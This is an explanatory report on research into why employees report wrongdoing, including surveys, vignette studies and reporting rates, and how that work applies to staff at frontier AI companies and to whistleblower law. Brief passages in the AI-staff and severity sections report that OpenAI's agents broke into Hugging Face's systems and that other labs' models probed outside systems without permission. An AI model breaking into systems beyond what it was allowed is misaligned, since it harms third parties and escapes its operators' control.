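# What predicts whether employees report wrongdoing, and how far it applies to AI researchers

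## What the research measures and how many people report

Whistleblowing is the disclosure, by current or former members of an organization, of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to act. The management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli gave this definition in 1985, and Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues call it widely accepted in *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, their 2021 review of 217 studies. It covers practices that are legal but immoral or illegitimate, and reports made inside the organization as well as leaks to the press. A nurse who tells the head of her ward about falsified charts makes what researchers call an internal report. A retired accountant who writes to a regulator about his old firm makes an external one. An engineer who complains only to his wife has not blown the whistle, because she is not in a position to do anything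 about the problem.

For more than forty years, organizational researchers have studied why some employees who see wrongdoing report it and others don't. The answers matter to anyone who relies on insiders to learn what an organization is doing, which now includes people who worry about frontier AI companies, the few firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general AI models. If one of these companies breaks its own safety rules, its staff may be the only people who know. But the researchers studied civil servants, nurses, auditors and many students, so it helps to know exactly what they measured.

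### From noticing to reporting

Researchers usually describe whistleblowing as a process, and a person can drop out at any step. The person first notices something, such as a missing test or an odd invoice, and has to judge it wrong rather than careless or unfamiliar. They then have to feel responsible for reporting it, since they may agree that it is wrong but think the manager or the auditor should raise it. Next they choose a reporting channel, which can be a line manager, a compliance office, a hotline, a board member or a regulator. The organization may then fix the problem, ignore the report or retaliate against the person who made it. Some people give up at that point, and others take the same concern to someone higher up or outside the organization.

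Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, went through the whole sequence. By his account in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he had doubts about the size and quality of the testing project and thought the early safety measures were ineffective. He consulted friends in the AI safety community, then took his concerns to OpenAI's board, and OpenAI dismissed him from the program. He has since told the story in public and helped raise money for a group that supports AI insiders. A survey with only the question "did you report it?" would record that he reported but not what happened before or after, and a survey of the people still on the project a month after his dismissal would have missed him.

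In this literature, an observer is an employee who has seen wrongdoing or has direct evidence of it, whether or not they speak up. The reporting rate is the share of observers who tell someone with the power to act. This rate leaves out employees who saw a problem but did not recognize it as wrongdoing. Where wrongdoing is hard to recognize, these employees may account for much of the silence.

### Five kinds of study

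The most direct method is to ask many employees whether they have seen wrongdoing and, if so, what they did. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) uses two such surveys by the Board, an independent agency that hears federal employees' appeals. The Board drew random samples of the federal workforce; 13,432 people answered in 1992 and about 42,000 in 2010, response rates of 64 and 58 percent. Surveys like these cover real events and include people who stayed silent as well as those who reported. But researchers have to rely on respondents' own accounts of the wrongdoing and how they reacted to it, and the surveys tend to miss anyone who has left. In 2010, some respondents said that their agency had fired them for reporting, although people who had lost their federal jobs should not have been in the sample unless the government had taken them back.

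Vignette studies don't need to find people who have observed wrongdoing. The researcher describes an invented case, such as a colleague taking a bribe, and asks people what they would do. The researcher can change one detail, such as the size of the bribe, and see how the answers change. But nobody in such a study has to report anyone. Of the 217 studies that Nicholls and colleagues reviewed, 53.9 percent used invented cases, 32.3 percent asked for general views on whistleblowing, and only 13.8 percent dealt with past events. They searched for research on intentions, which biases the count toward such studies. Still, Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, searched the usual databases for studies that measured behavior and found only a handful.

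Researchers can also start from frauds that have already come to light and use court files and press reports to work out who exposed each one. The stakes in these archival studies were real and often enormous, and the evidence does not rely on people to remember their own conduct accurately. The data can show how much employees contribute to exposing fraud compared with auditors or journalists, but they cannot provide a reporting rate because they exclude frauds that were never exposed.

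Experiments are the best way to settle questions of cause. In a typical laboratory experiment, participants play employees who see another player cheat, and the experimenter randomly varies the reward for reporting. Fischer et al. (2024), in *The role of personality in whistleblowing*, cite research showing that people report more as financial incentives rise. Oelrich describes a 1984 experiment about reporting a professor's errors, in which female students were more likely than male students to blow the whistle, though the sample was very small. Laboratory experiments are less realistic than field experiments in real workplaces because participants' livelihoods don't depend on what they decide. But few employers will let a researcher stage a fraud, so field researchers are more likely to test a new hotline or training course.

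Case collections provide detail about individual cases but not reporting rates. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, assembled cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and recorded dozens of features of each. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, has published the cases of 6 named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from frontier AI and big technology companies. Collections of whistleblowers leave out people who saw wrongdoing and didn't report it. If most of the whistleblowers turned out to be angry at their managers, one would still need to know how many of their silent colleagues were just as angry. Finding whistleblowers is also slow. Oelrich mentions a team that needed four years to identify and contact 127 of them.

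### Intentions and acts

Much of the research measures what people say they would do, so it matters whether the factors that affect intentions also affect acts. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, covering 193 correlations from 26 samples with 18,781 people in all. Characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing were more strongly related to intentions than to actual reporting. Taken at face value, this means vignette studies make whistleblowing look more predictable than it is.

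Oelrich urges caution because the pooled studies used different designs and, for several variables, the meta-analysis had figures for only one side of the comparison (for age, it had data on intentions but not on behavior). The correlations with intentions may also be stronger simply because people who report their attitudes and then their intentions in one questionnaire about an invented case tend to give answers that agree with each other. Real cases differ in many ways that no questionnaire records, and that variation weakens correlations.

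Oelrich put both groups into a single survey to avoid the difference in designs. In 2017, 1,416 employees of private companies in China, Germany and Russia answered it. He asked whether they had ever suspected a significant economic crime, such as fraud or corruption, at their current company. Nearly one in five had, and he asked them whether they had reported it and what they had feared. The rest read a short invented case of the same kind and said whether they would report it and what they would fear.

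Fear of retaliation and compliance measures predicted reporting in both groups, but more strongly among people with a real case than among those with an invented one. On a five-point scale of reporting, each extra point of fear was associated with a drop of 0.32 in real cases and 0.08 in invented ones. Each additional compliance measure, such as a code of conduct or staff training, was associated with a rise of 0.59 in real cases and 0.30 in invented ones. Tenure, rank and gender made no detectable difference in either group. Oelrich concludes that people who imagine a dilemma identify the right considerations but underestimate how much they matter.

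That conclusion rests partly on how he coded the answers. People with a real case could only say yes or no, which he entered as 5 and 1, while people with an invented case could choose anything in between. Pushing answers to the ends of a scale tends to enlarge the coefficients, regardless of how people actually decide. Oelrich also ran the analysis with yes-or-no outcomes for both groups, and compliance measures then no longer had a larger coefficient in real cases. It was 0.72 for real cases and 0.77 or 0.90 for invented ones, depending on how he split the scale. The coefficient for fear was −0.40 for real cases and −0.10 or −0.35 for invented ones, and the gap between −0.40 and −0.35 could easily be due to chance. The claim about fear therefore has some support, but the claim about compliance measures has little.

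The fear measure has two more weaknesses. One of its three questions was whether the company would investigate thoroughly, which measures doubt about results more than fear of retaliation. Also, people with a real case recalled their fears afterwards, when those who had stayed silent had a motive to remember being afraid.

Oelrich's two groups consist of different people, so the survey cannot show whether employees who say they would report go on to do it. It does suggest that vignette studies are a fair guide to which factors matter but a poor guide to how much they matter. The meta-analysis also suggests that they are a poor guide to the size of effects, although its effects were larger for intentions and Oelrich's main estimates were larger for actual reporting.

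### Reporting rates

Published reporting rates range from under a third to nearly three-quarters. The lowest, 31 percent, comes from a 1983 survey of federal employees by the Merit Systems Protection Board. According to GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (1992), a fact sheet from the audit office of the US Congress, 69 percent of those who knew of misconduct did not report it. Gallup, the polling company, has found a rate of about 40 percent, and Ethisphere, which surveys corporate workforces about ethics, has found about half. The highest rates come from Whistling While They Work 2, a study of organizations in Australia and New Zealand.

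| Survey | Observers | Share who reported |
|---|---|---|
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 1983, as cited by GAO | US federal employees who knew of misconduct | 31% |
| U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 1992 | US federal employees who saw illegal or wasteful activity in the past year | 60%, including those who told only co-workers, family or friends |
| U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | As in 1992 | 65%, on the same count |
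| Gallup | Employees | About 40% |
| Ethisphere | Employees of companies it surveyed | About 50% |
| Whistling While They Work 2 | Staff of organizations in Australia and New Zealand | 69 to 74% |

Much of the spread can come from what counts as reporting. In 1992 and 2010 the Board gave observers a list of people they might have told and let them choose several. In 2010, 35.0 percent said they had not reported the activity, so about 65 percent had told somebody. But the list included co-workers (told by 35.9 percent) and family or friends (told by 20.5 percent), who can seldom fix anything. Only 33.4 percent had told their immediate supervisor. The reporting rate in the strict sense therefore lies between 33 and 65 percent, a range that includes both Gallup's figure and Ethisphere's.

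The surveys also ask about different kinds of wrongdoing. When the Board asked observers in 2010 about the most serious wrongdoing they had seen, 38.9 percent named waste from a badly managed program and 4.6 percent named a danger to public health or safety, so the federal reporting rate is largely a rate for reporting waste. Oelrich asked about significant economic crime, and his published averages and correlations imply that roughly four in ten of his observers had reported it. The period covered also matters. The Board asked about the past twelve months and Oelrich about a person's whole time at the company, and over a longer period people probably forget the minor wrongdoing they didn't report.

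Measured reporting rates also depend on who is surveyed. The Board sampled the federal workforce at random, but Whistling While They Work 2 depended on organizations that agreed to take part. An employer that lets researchers study how it handles reports probably handles them better than most, and companies that commission ethics surveys may be unusual in the same way. Both of these samples are likely to show higher reporting rates than is typical.

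There is only thin evidence that the Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress passed in 1989, caused the rise from 31 percent in 1983 to 60 percent in 1992. In GAO's 1992 survey, about 73 percent of federal employees said they had at best some knowledge of how the law protected them. An earlier law, from 1978, had brought no measurable progress between 1980 and 1983. If the 1983 figure left out people who had told only friends and co-workers, a change in counting would explain a good part of the rise. The Board's 1992 and 2010 surveys are safer to compare, and the share of observers who told their immediate supervisor changed little between them, from 35.9 to 33.4 percent.

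Ethisphere's data also show a large intention-behavior gap, the difference between how many people say they would report misconduct and how many observers do. Ninety-three percent of employees said they would report misconduct, but 50 percent of those who had seen some had done so. Part of the gap surely arises because people overestimate their willingness to report. But people who answer the hypothetical question probably picture a clear and serious case, while many of the cases observers saw were petty or ambiguous. Observers may also be concentrated in workplaces where misconduct is common and speaking up goes badly.

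The gap between how many employees say they would report misconduct and how many do report it also depends on the question. When GAO asked federal employees in 1992 how willing they would be to report misconduct, it offered "undecided" as an answer. 24 percent chose it, and only 57 percent said they were willing. In the Board's survey of the same year, 60 percent of observers had told someone, which leaves no gap, but 36 percent had told their immediate supervisor, which leaves a gap of 21 points. The evidence supports only a rough estimate that between a third and two-thirds of observers in an ordinary organization tell somebody able to act.

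### Staff at frontier AI companies

Even that much is missing for frontier AI companies. The relevant employees are mainly the researchers and engineers who build and test the models. Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, estimated in his interview with Labenz that a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to see the most serious problems, while outside evaluators and suppliers see only part of what happens. Outsiders depend on insiders because a company can train a model and use it internally before anyone else has examined it. AIWI argues in its campaign text *Call on AI Companies* that many risks are visible only from inside because the work is complex and secret. An incident in July 2026 gives this some support. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, according to *The White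 House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), a commentary by Koch and two co-authors.

Nobody appears to have published a reporting rate for AI company employees. Most of the available figures are counts of people who spoke out. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2024 asking for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 prompted by growing concern about the technology. Signing a letter about where an industry is heading is not the same as reporting something one has seen, and neither count comes with the denominator needed to calculate a rate.

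Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82 percent of the AI workers who answered had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54 percent had done so more than once. This is weak evidence that people hold back, and it doesn't measure how often they report. The remaining 18 percent is not a reporting rate, because someone who kept quiet about one concern may have raised others, and a concern about accuracy can fall well short of wrongdoing. The term "AI workers" can also include people who don't work at a frontier company.

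AIWI's earlier survey, which Koch described to Labenz while it was still collecting answers, covered a more relevant group, insiders. About half had little confidence in their ability to assess risks. This suggests that much of the difficulty arises at the second step of the process, judging that something is wrong, before anyone counts as an observer. However, AIWI recruited respondents through its own network and a public call, and people who answer a whistleblowing group's questions are unlikely to be typical of their colleagues.

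An anonymous survey that AIWI was running in 2026 may provide better data. AIWI developed it with Coventry University in England for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns staff could raise, what keeps them from speaking, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. Every question is optional, even the name of the employer, so AIWI has to check by other means that respondents work at these companies. It uses controlled entry links and trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and it looks for inconsistent answers afterwards. AIWI also tells respondents that it collects no metadata, yet lists metadata on survey completion among its checks, an inconsistency that nervous AI researchers may notice. It plans to publish a report, but no results had appeared by early December 2026. The results may not include a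 reporting rate, since the announced topics do not include whether respondents have seen wrongdoing and what they did about it.

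## How serious and how clear the wrongdoing is

A reporting rate averages over very different cases, from an observer who holds a forged invoice with a name on it to one who increasingly suspects that a program wastes money. Researchers have long expected more serious wrongdoing to be reported more often, because worse consequences make an observer more likely to conclude that somebody must respond and that going over a manager's head is justified. They have also studied how good the evidence is and whether the act keeps happening, has identifiable victims or broke a well-known rule.

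### Types of wrongdoing

*Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?* (Near et al., 2004) compared types of wrongdoing in a survey of employees at a large US military base. Employees who had observed mismanagement, sexual harassment or unspecified legal violations were significantly more likely to report than those who had observed stealing, waste, safety problems or discrimination. Severity alone does not explain the difference, since employees were less likely to report safety problems, which can kill someone, and theft, which breaks a rule every employee knows. Identifiable victims don't explain it either, since harassment and discrimination both have them, but employees were more likely to report harassment.

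The type of wrongdoing is probably a proxy for several features. Near and colleagues found that type was also related to the cost of the wrongdoing and the quality of the evidence. A woman whose boss harasses her knows what happened, but if she suspects that he passed her over for promotion because of her sex, she has to compare her record with files she can't see. "Safety problems" can also range from a missing handrail to a faulty ejection seat. If the base had many minor hazards and few serious ones, the lower reporting of safety problems is weak evidence of how its staff would respond to a serious one.

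Somers and Casal (2011), in *Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing*, studied a narrower group, management accountants, and focused on financial fraud. The type of wrongdoing again affected how likely the accountants were to report it, and was related to how serious they thought it was. Accountants are trained to recognize fraud, so a failure to notice wrongdoing is less likely to explain the differences. That training makes them a closer match than base employees for the specialists who test AI models.

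Neither study isolates the effect of severity or evidence, because people who observe different kinds of wrongdoing also differ in where they work and whom they work for. Vignette studies can isolate these effects but may overstate them, as Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran's meta-analysis suggests. Severity probably makes reporting more likely, but how much it does so in real cases is much less certain.

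### Danger to life

In 2010 the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board asked federal employees how important each of nine considerations would be in encouraging them to report an illegal or wasteful activity, and they put danger to life first.

| Consideration | Very important | Very or somewhat important |
|---|---|---|
| The activity might endanger people's lives | 91.2% | 97% |
| It had serious costs for the government | 60.0% | 92% |
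| The employee would have protection from reprisal | 59.3% | 62% as printed, probably 85% |
| Something would be done to correct it | 57.4% | 90% |
| The employee's identity would stay confidential | 52.6% | 80% |
| It was a serious ethical violation, though it cost little | 48.5% | 82% |
| The wrongdoers would face punishment | 38.3% | 71% |
| Management would recognize the good deed | 16.8% | 34% |
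| The employee could receive a cash award | 6.7% | 16% |

The Board concluded that saving lives mattered more to employees than whether they would be punished or rewarded. The figures support that, but the gap between saving lives and protection from reprisal is probably smaller than it appears in the Board's chart. The published percentages for protection from reprisal add up to only 76.9. If the 2.5 percent printed for "somewhat important" should be 25.6, they add up to exactly 100, and protection from reprisal moves from seventh place to fourth. The 62 percent who called it important also looks like a misprint because the share was 92.6 percent in 1992.

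These answers show only what respondents said would motivate them. Ranking a cash award above human lives would be embarrassing even in an anonymous survey. Few respondents are likely to have faced that choice recently, since observers seldom named a danger to health or safety as the worst thing they had seen. The base employees, who were describing real events, reported safety problems less often than mismanagement. The two results are compatible if the Board's question made people think of an obvious, immediate danger, while many of the hazards on the base were small or uncertain.

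### Waiting for proof

The Board also gave employees a list of 21 possible concerns and asked how much each would affect their decision to report if they saw wrongdoing the next day. The most common concern was whether they had enough proof, which 74 percent said would affect their decision to some or a great extent. The next most common were that the event might not count as fraud, waste, abuse, unlawful behavior or a danger, and that it might not be serious enough, at 58 percent each. Only 37 percent said the same about being suspended, demoted or fired.

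Employees therefore hold themselves to a stricter standard than the law does. Under federal whistleblower law, the test is whether a disinterested observer who knew the same facts could reasonably conclude that there was wrongdoing, so the employee doesn't have to be right. Still, worry about proof is hard to separate from fear of punishment. A mistaken accusation gives a hostile manager an excuse to punish the employee, so a frightened employee has good reason to want more evidence.

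Waiting for proof can be sensible when more evidence is coming. A second odd invoice is harder to dismiss as a slip than the first, which is one reason to expect repeated wrongdoing to produce more reports. In the Board's survey, 35 percent said that believing the wrongdoing would not happen again would affect their decision. But some evidence never comes or comes only when the harm occurs.

An observer who is unsure also looks at how other people react. If senior colleagues have seen the same figures and seem calm, a junior employee may reasonably take that as evidence that nothing is wrong, but the senior colleagues may be relying on one another's calm in the same way. Thirty-four percent of the Board's respondents said they would give weight to a belief that someone else had already reported the problem.

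People can also change their minds about what they saw. A failed check that alarms an engineer in March may seem like an equipment quirk by June if nothing has gone wrong in between. He then no longer counts as an observer of wrongdoing, so he isn't included in the reporting rate.

Software projects are a useful comparison because the bad news is often a forecast and usually nobody has broken a law. H. Jeff Smith and Mark Keil (2003), in *The reluctance to report bad news on troubled software projects*, adapted the step-by-step model of whistleblowing to explain why executives learn so late that a project is failing. In an earlier role-playing experiment with Gordon Depledge, *Keeping mum as the project goes under* (2001), they found that participants were more inclined to pass on bad news when a failure would do more damage and when someone on the project had behaved wrongly. ChongWoo Park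 and Keil (2009), in *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects*, found that a climate of silence made participants less willing to report.

The projects were invented, so the results have the usual weakness of studies of intentions. They do suggest that an engineer can hold back bad news even when nobody has committed a crime, simply because colleagues can dispute the judgment that a project will fail. But with a software project, unlike a dangerous AI model, the delivery date eventually shows who was right.

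### A falsified test and a reckless training run

Suppose an evaluator at a frontier AI company tests whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. The model scores above the limit in the company's own safety policy, but somebody changes the score in the published report to one below the limit. The evaluator has both the original results and the report. She can see that the scores differ whatever she thinks about the future of AI, and anyone she tells can check them.

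An engineer at the same company thinks the next training run is reckless because he expects it to produce a model that staff can't reliably control. His managers have seen the same evidence and decided to go ahead. Some experts share his fear and others find it far-fetched. No law forbids the run, nobody has been harmed, and if he is right, the harm itself may be the first proof. He would mostly be reporting a disagreement. The Board quotes a federal appeals court's remark that disagreement with supervisors over work is a normal part of most occupations.

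The management scholar Thomas Jones argued in 1991 that the moral force of an issue depends on the size of the harm, how likely it is, how soon it will come, how concentrated it is on particular people and how far others agree that the act is wrong. The reckless training run may threaten more harm than almost any ordinary wrongdoing, but it is weak on the other four factors. An employee who fears a catastrophe could sincerely say that the activity "might endanger people's lives", which the Board's respondents ranked as the most important consideration. But he would lack sufficient proof, which was their greatest worry.

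The evidence from other workplaces therefore suggests that AI staff will report a falsified test more readily than a reckless training run. It also helps explain why some of the best-known warnings from AI insiders have been open letters and resignations. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). He was objecting to the companies' direction, which no investigator could confirm or refute by checking records. His case shows that some people speak out even when the wrongdoing is ambiguous, but not how many of his colleagues share his view and have said nothing.

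Many real cases will lie between the two. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis published by AIWI (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), lists things an outside evaluator might notice while testing a company's model. The company might misrepresent results to a regulator, which is about as clear as the falsified test. It might publish only some of the results, or set up a test so that it predictably understates what the model can do. An employee who suspects the last of these has to show that a better test was available and that the people who designed this one knew it, and the designers can reply that every test involves choices.

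The warnings at OpenAI that Lau and colleagues describe, citing The New York Times, also belong in this middle ground. Employees said that oversight of model testing was weak, and executives reportedly dismissed the warnings to keep releases on schedule. An outsider can check whether anyone was watching a test, but how much oversight is enough is a matter of judgment unless the company has written down a standard. This is a practical argument for detailed safety policies, which let an employee compare what the company does with what it promised without first having to win an argument about risk.

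Events can also make a concern clearer. Early in 2026, an engineer who worried that a model might break out of its test environment could offer only a prediction, but after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the engineer could cite a precedent. By the end of September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had disclosed further cases in which their models broke into or probed outside systems without permission. Fears about containment should now be easier to report than they were a year ago. No comparable events have made fears about a model far more capable than today's clearer.

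### What the law lets AI employees report

Most whistleblower laws make the same distinction between the two cases, because they protect reports of illegal conduct. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who signed the 2024 open letter complained about this limit. No single US federal law covers whistleblowers in private companies. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of publicly traded companies with AI products, but only if they disclose securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of the securities regulator's rules. A report of a falsified safety test might qualify if the test misled investors, but a report about a training run that the company had described honestly would not.

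Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that California's general whistleblower statute also protects only reports of violations of law. They consider a case in which a company discovers that its new model can plan cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage, adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to bypass, and publicly misrepresents the test results. In June 2025, they thought it highly uncertain whether the company had broken any law, and doubted that an employee who told the government would have any recourse if fired.

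SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has been in force since January 2026 and fills part of this gap. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and forbids large developers to make such statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The falsified weapons test would therefore probably break the law, and the evaluator could report it as a breach. Bullock and Arnold's case is less certain. Sayidali and colleagues give the law's threshold for a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Tens of millions of dollars is far below that, so the employee would probably have to show that the company had misdescribed its compliance with its framework.

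SB 53 also protects some reports of danger where nobody has broken a law, but only if the danger reaches the same catastrophic threshold. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who objects to the training run may have no such responsibility. He can't fall back on the general statute either, because he can't name a law that the company has broken.

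European Union rules also start from breaches of law, but they may cover more of the engineer's case. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and the AI Act, which generally applies from 2 August 2026, extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act. They can report on reasonable suspicion, including about a breach that hasn't happened yet but very likely will. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An engineer who reasonably suspects that his company has skipped that work can report a suspected breach, even if nobody can say whether the model will do any harm. If the company has made a serious assessment and he merely disagrees with it, he has no breach to report. The Directive works through the national laws of the member states, so a researcher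 employed in San Francisco can't rely on it.

The proposed US *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) comes closest to covering a danger that is not illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025. The bill covers security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, as well as "AI violations". An AI violation is either any breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

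Much would depend on the bill's wording. Sayidali and colleagues note that the law has for decades protected federal employees who disclose "substantial and specific" dangers, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. Whistleblowers would also need only a reasonable belief that such a danger exists. But Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would probably not protect reports about highly speculative future harms. An engineer who says that the company has disconnected the system that monitors the training run, and explains what could follow, has a much better claim to protection than one who says that the company is moving too fast.

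Gitau and colleagues object to the phrase about an appropriate response, which they call unprecedented in federal whistleblowing law. An employee would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, and the company could cite almost any measure as a response. This would hurt the engineer more than the evaluator, since a company that plans a risky training run will usually have a risk assessment to show. They also criticize the restriction to federal law. An employee who told the government that her company was violating SB 53 would not be reporting an AI violation unless the facts also involved a federal offense or a qualifying danger. It is also unclear whether the bill would cover staff of independent testing organizations, who have no contract of their own with the AI company and may be the first to notice that a published score is wrong.

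The bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions in 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. On 16 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations wrote to Senate leaders and still listed whistleblower protections among the measures that deserved attention. By mid-October the defense bill had passed the House but only the committee stage in the Senate, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Three broader bills on frontier AI were also before Congress in early December. None of them would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), so California could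 keep its own rules if one passed.

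## Whether people expect a report to change anything

When federal employees saw wrongdoing and told nobody, the reason they gave most often was that nothing would be done about it, according to the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984). About 70 percent of the employees who saw wrongdoing told nobody in 1980, and the figure had barely changed by 1983. Congress had first protected federal whistleblowers in 1978, on the assumption that fear of retaliation keeps employees quiet. Senator Robert Dole said the measure would encourage employees to disclose waste and danger "without the fear of reprisal". Most whistleblower laws make the same assumption and promise protection from retaliation.

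These employees lacked perceived efficacy, an observer's belief that reporting wrongdoing will lead someone to stop or correct it. Employees without that belief have little reason to report, even if a law prohibits retaliation.

### What silent employees say

The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board let people who had stayed silent choose more than one reason. The 1980 survey covered only some agencies, so the fairest comparison with 1983 uses the 14 agencies in both surveys. The Board's *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993) gives the 1992 figures.

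| Reason for silence | 1980, 14 agencies | 1983, 14 agencies | 1983, all agencies | 1992, all agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing would be done | 53% | 53% | 61% | 59% |
| Nothing could be done | 20% | 13% | – | 10% |
| Reporting was too great a risk | 20% | 37% | 34% | 28% |
| Afraid of retaliation at work | – | – | – | 33% |

In 1992, among employees who saw wrongdoing and didn't report it, almost six times as many thought that nothing would be done as thought that nothing could be done. Most of them apparently believed that their managers could fix the problem but wouldn't.

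These percentages describe only the people who stayed silent, and there were fewer of them in 1992. Reporting rose from 30 percent of observers in 1983 to 50 percent in 1992, not counting reports made only to family, friends or co-workers. Among all observers, the share who stayed silent and expected no action fell from about 43 to 30 percent, and the share who stayed silent and thought reporting too risky fell from about 24 to 14 percent. Both shares fell even though more of the people who reported said they had met with reprisal or threats. The Board suggested that the 1989 whistleblower law and new programs asking staff to help solve problems had both contributed, but its survey can't separate their effects.

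In 2010 the Board asked all respondents, including those who had seen no wrongdoing, about its list of 21 concerns. The table groups the concerns by subject.

| Subject | Share who said the concern would affect their decision to some or a great extent |
|---|---|
| Evidence and seriousness | Having sufficient proof 74%; might not count as wrongdoing 58%; might not be serious enough 58% |
| Result of a report | Nothing would be done 54%; nothing could be done 41% |
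| Retaliation and career | Other retaliation 39%; suspension, demotion or dismissal 37%; performance appraisal 36%; less tolerance of small mistakes 35%; promotion 31%; fewer favors 28%; performance award 25%; training 20% |
| Colleagues and the agency | Relations with co-workers 41%; the agency's reputation 36%; getting someone in trouble 33%; seeming disloyal 32%; prompting other investigations 21% |
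| Need for a report and where to make it | Would not happen again 35%; someone else had reported it 34%; not knowing whom to tell 33% |

The Board concluded that whether the agency would act mattered more to employees than any unpleasant consequence for themselves. This is true of each consequence separately, but not necessarily of all of them together. The Board offered two answers about results and about ten about unpleasant consequences for the employee, so it counted people who feared for their promotion separately from people who feared a bad appraisal. The percentages don't show how many people had at least one such fear, and the number could easily exceed 54 percent. The 1992 list also splits fear across several answers. Two are in the first table, and in a third, 20 percent of silent observers said they had worried that their identity would come out. Depending on how much the three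 answers overlap, between 33 and 81 percent of silent observers were afraid of something.

The gap also nearly disappears when employees are asked what would encourage them to report. In the Board's 2010 survey, almost equal shares of respondents called correction of the problem and protection from reprisal very important. In GAO's 1992 survey, 90 percent gave great or very great importance to correction of the problem and 84 percent to protection, with a margin of error of up to 5 points on each. Federal employees' own answers therefore support the view that expecting a report to fix the problem matters about as much as fear of reprisal, but not that it matters more.

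### Where the belief comes from

Some employees expect a report to change nothing because they have reported before and nothing changed. One respondent to the Board's 1992 survey had reported waste and was told that managers would correct it next time, but it had since happened twice more. Another had kept quiet because the supervisors seemed to know about the problem already and to have chosen to ignore it. The Board also warns that employees who see a manager dismiss a colleague's concern may decide that their own isn't worth raising.

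Managers can create the same impression by accident. An employee who makes a report and hears nothing more can't tell a careful, confidential investigation from no investigation. The Board therefore advises managers to tell the employee what they did, or at least that they acted, if privacy law or a criminal case prevents them from giving details. It also advises managers who find no wrongdoing to explain why and encourage the employee to come forward again. The advice is sensible, but the Board did not test whether feedback leads to more reports.

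Employees also have reason to doubt that managers will stop wrongdoing they benefit from. A manager loses little by dismissing a clerk who steals, but may lose a great deal by ending a practice that brings in revenue or keeps a project on schedule. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (Krügel and Uhl, 2023) cites surveys of company employees by the accounting firm Ernst & Young. In the Asia-Pacific region, 49 percent of respondents thought senior managers would ignore unethical behavior to reach revenue targets. Worldwide, only 35 to 45 percent believed that their company had ever penalized anyone for breaking its standards.

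Reporting rates in the 1992 federal survey fit this explanation but don't prove it. Observers reported 78 percent of dangers to public health or safety, but only 35 percent of cases of someone using an official position for personal benefit. The Board thought observers might have been less confident that anyone would act against the second kind of wrongdoing, or might have found it less serious. The high reporting rate for dangers suggests that the reluctance to report safety problems at the military base in Near and colleagues' study was not typical of federal employees.

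The management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken called the wider pattern organizational silence in 2000. They argued that managers who dislike bad news and assume they know best set up routines that discourage it, and that employees then compare experiences and come to share the belief that speaking up is useless and dangerous. James Detert and Amy Edmondson added in 2011 that employees follow unspoken rules, such as not criticizing a project the boss helped to create and not raising a problem without solid data. People can bring these rules from earlier jobs, so they may be wrongly convinced that their current manager wouldn't welcome a report. Employees can therefore greatly underestimate the chance that a report would work.

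### A simple decision rule

A short formula shows how efficacy and fear combine. Let p be the chance that a report works and B the value the observer puts on stopping the harm. D is the felt duty to report whatever the result, q is the chance of retaliation and C is what retaliation would cost. An observer who weighs only these things reports if

p × B + D > q × C

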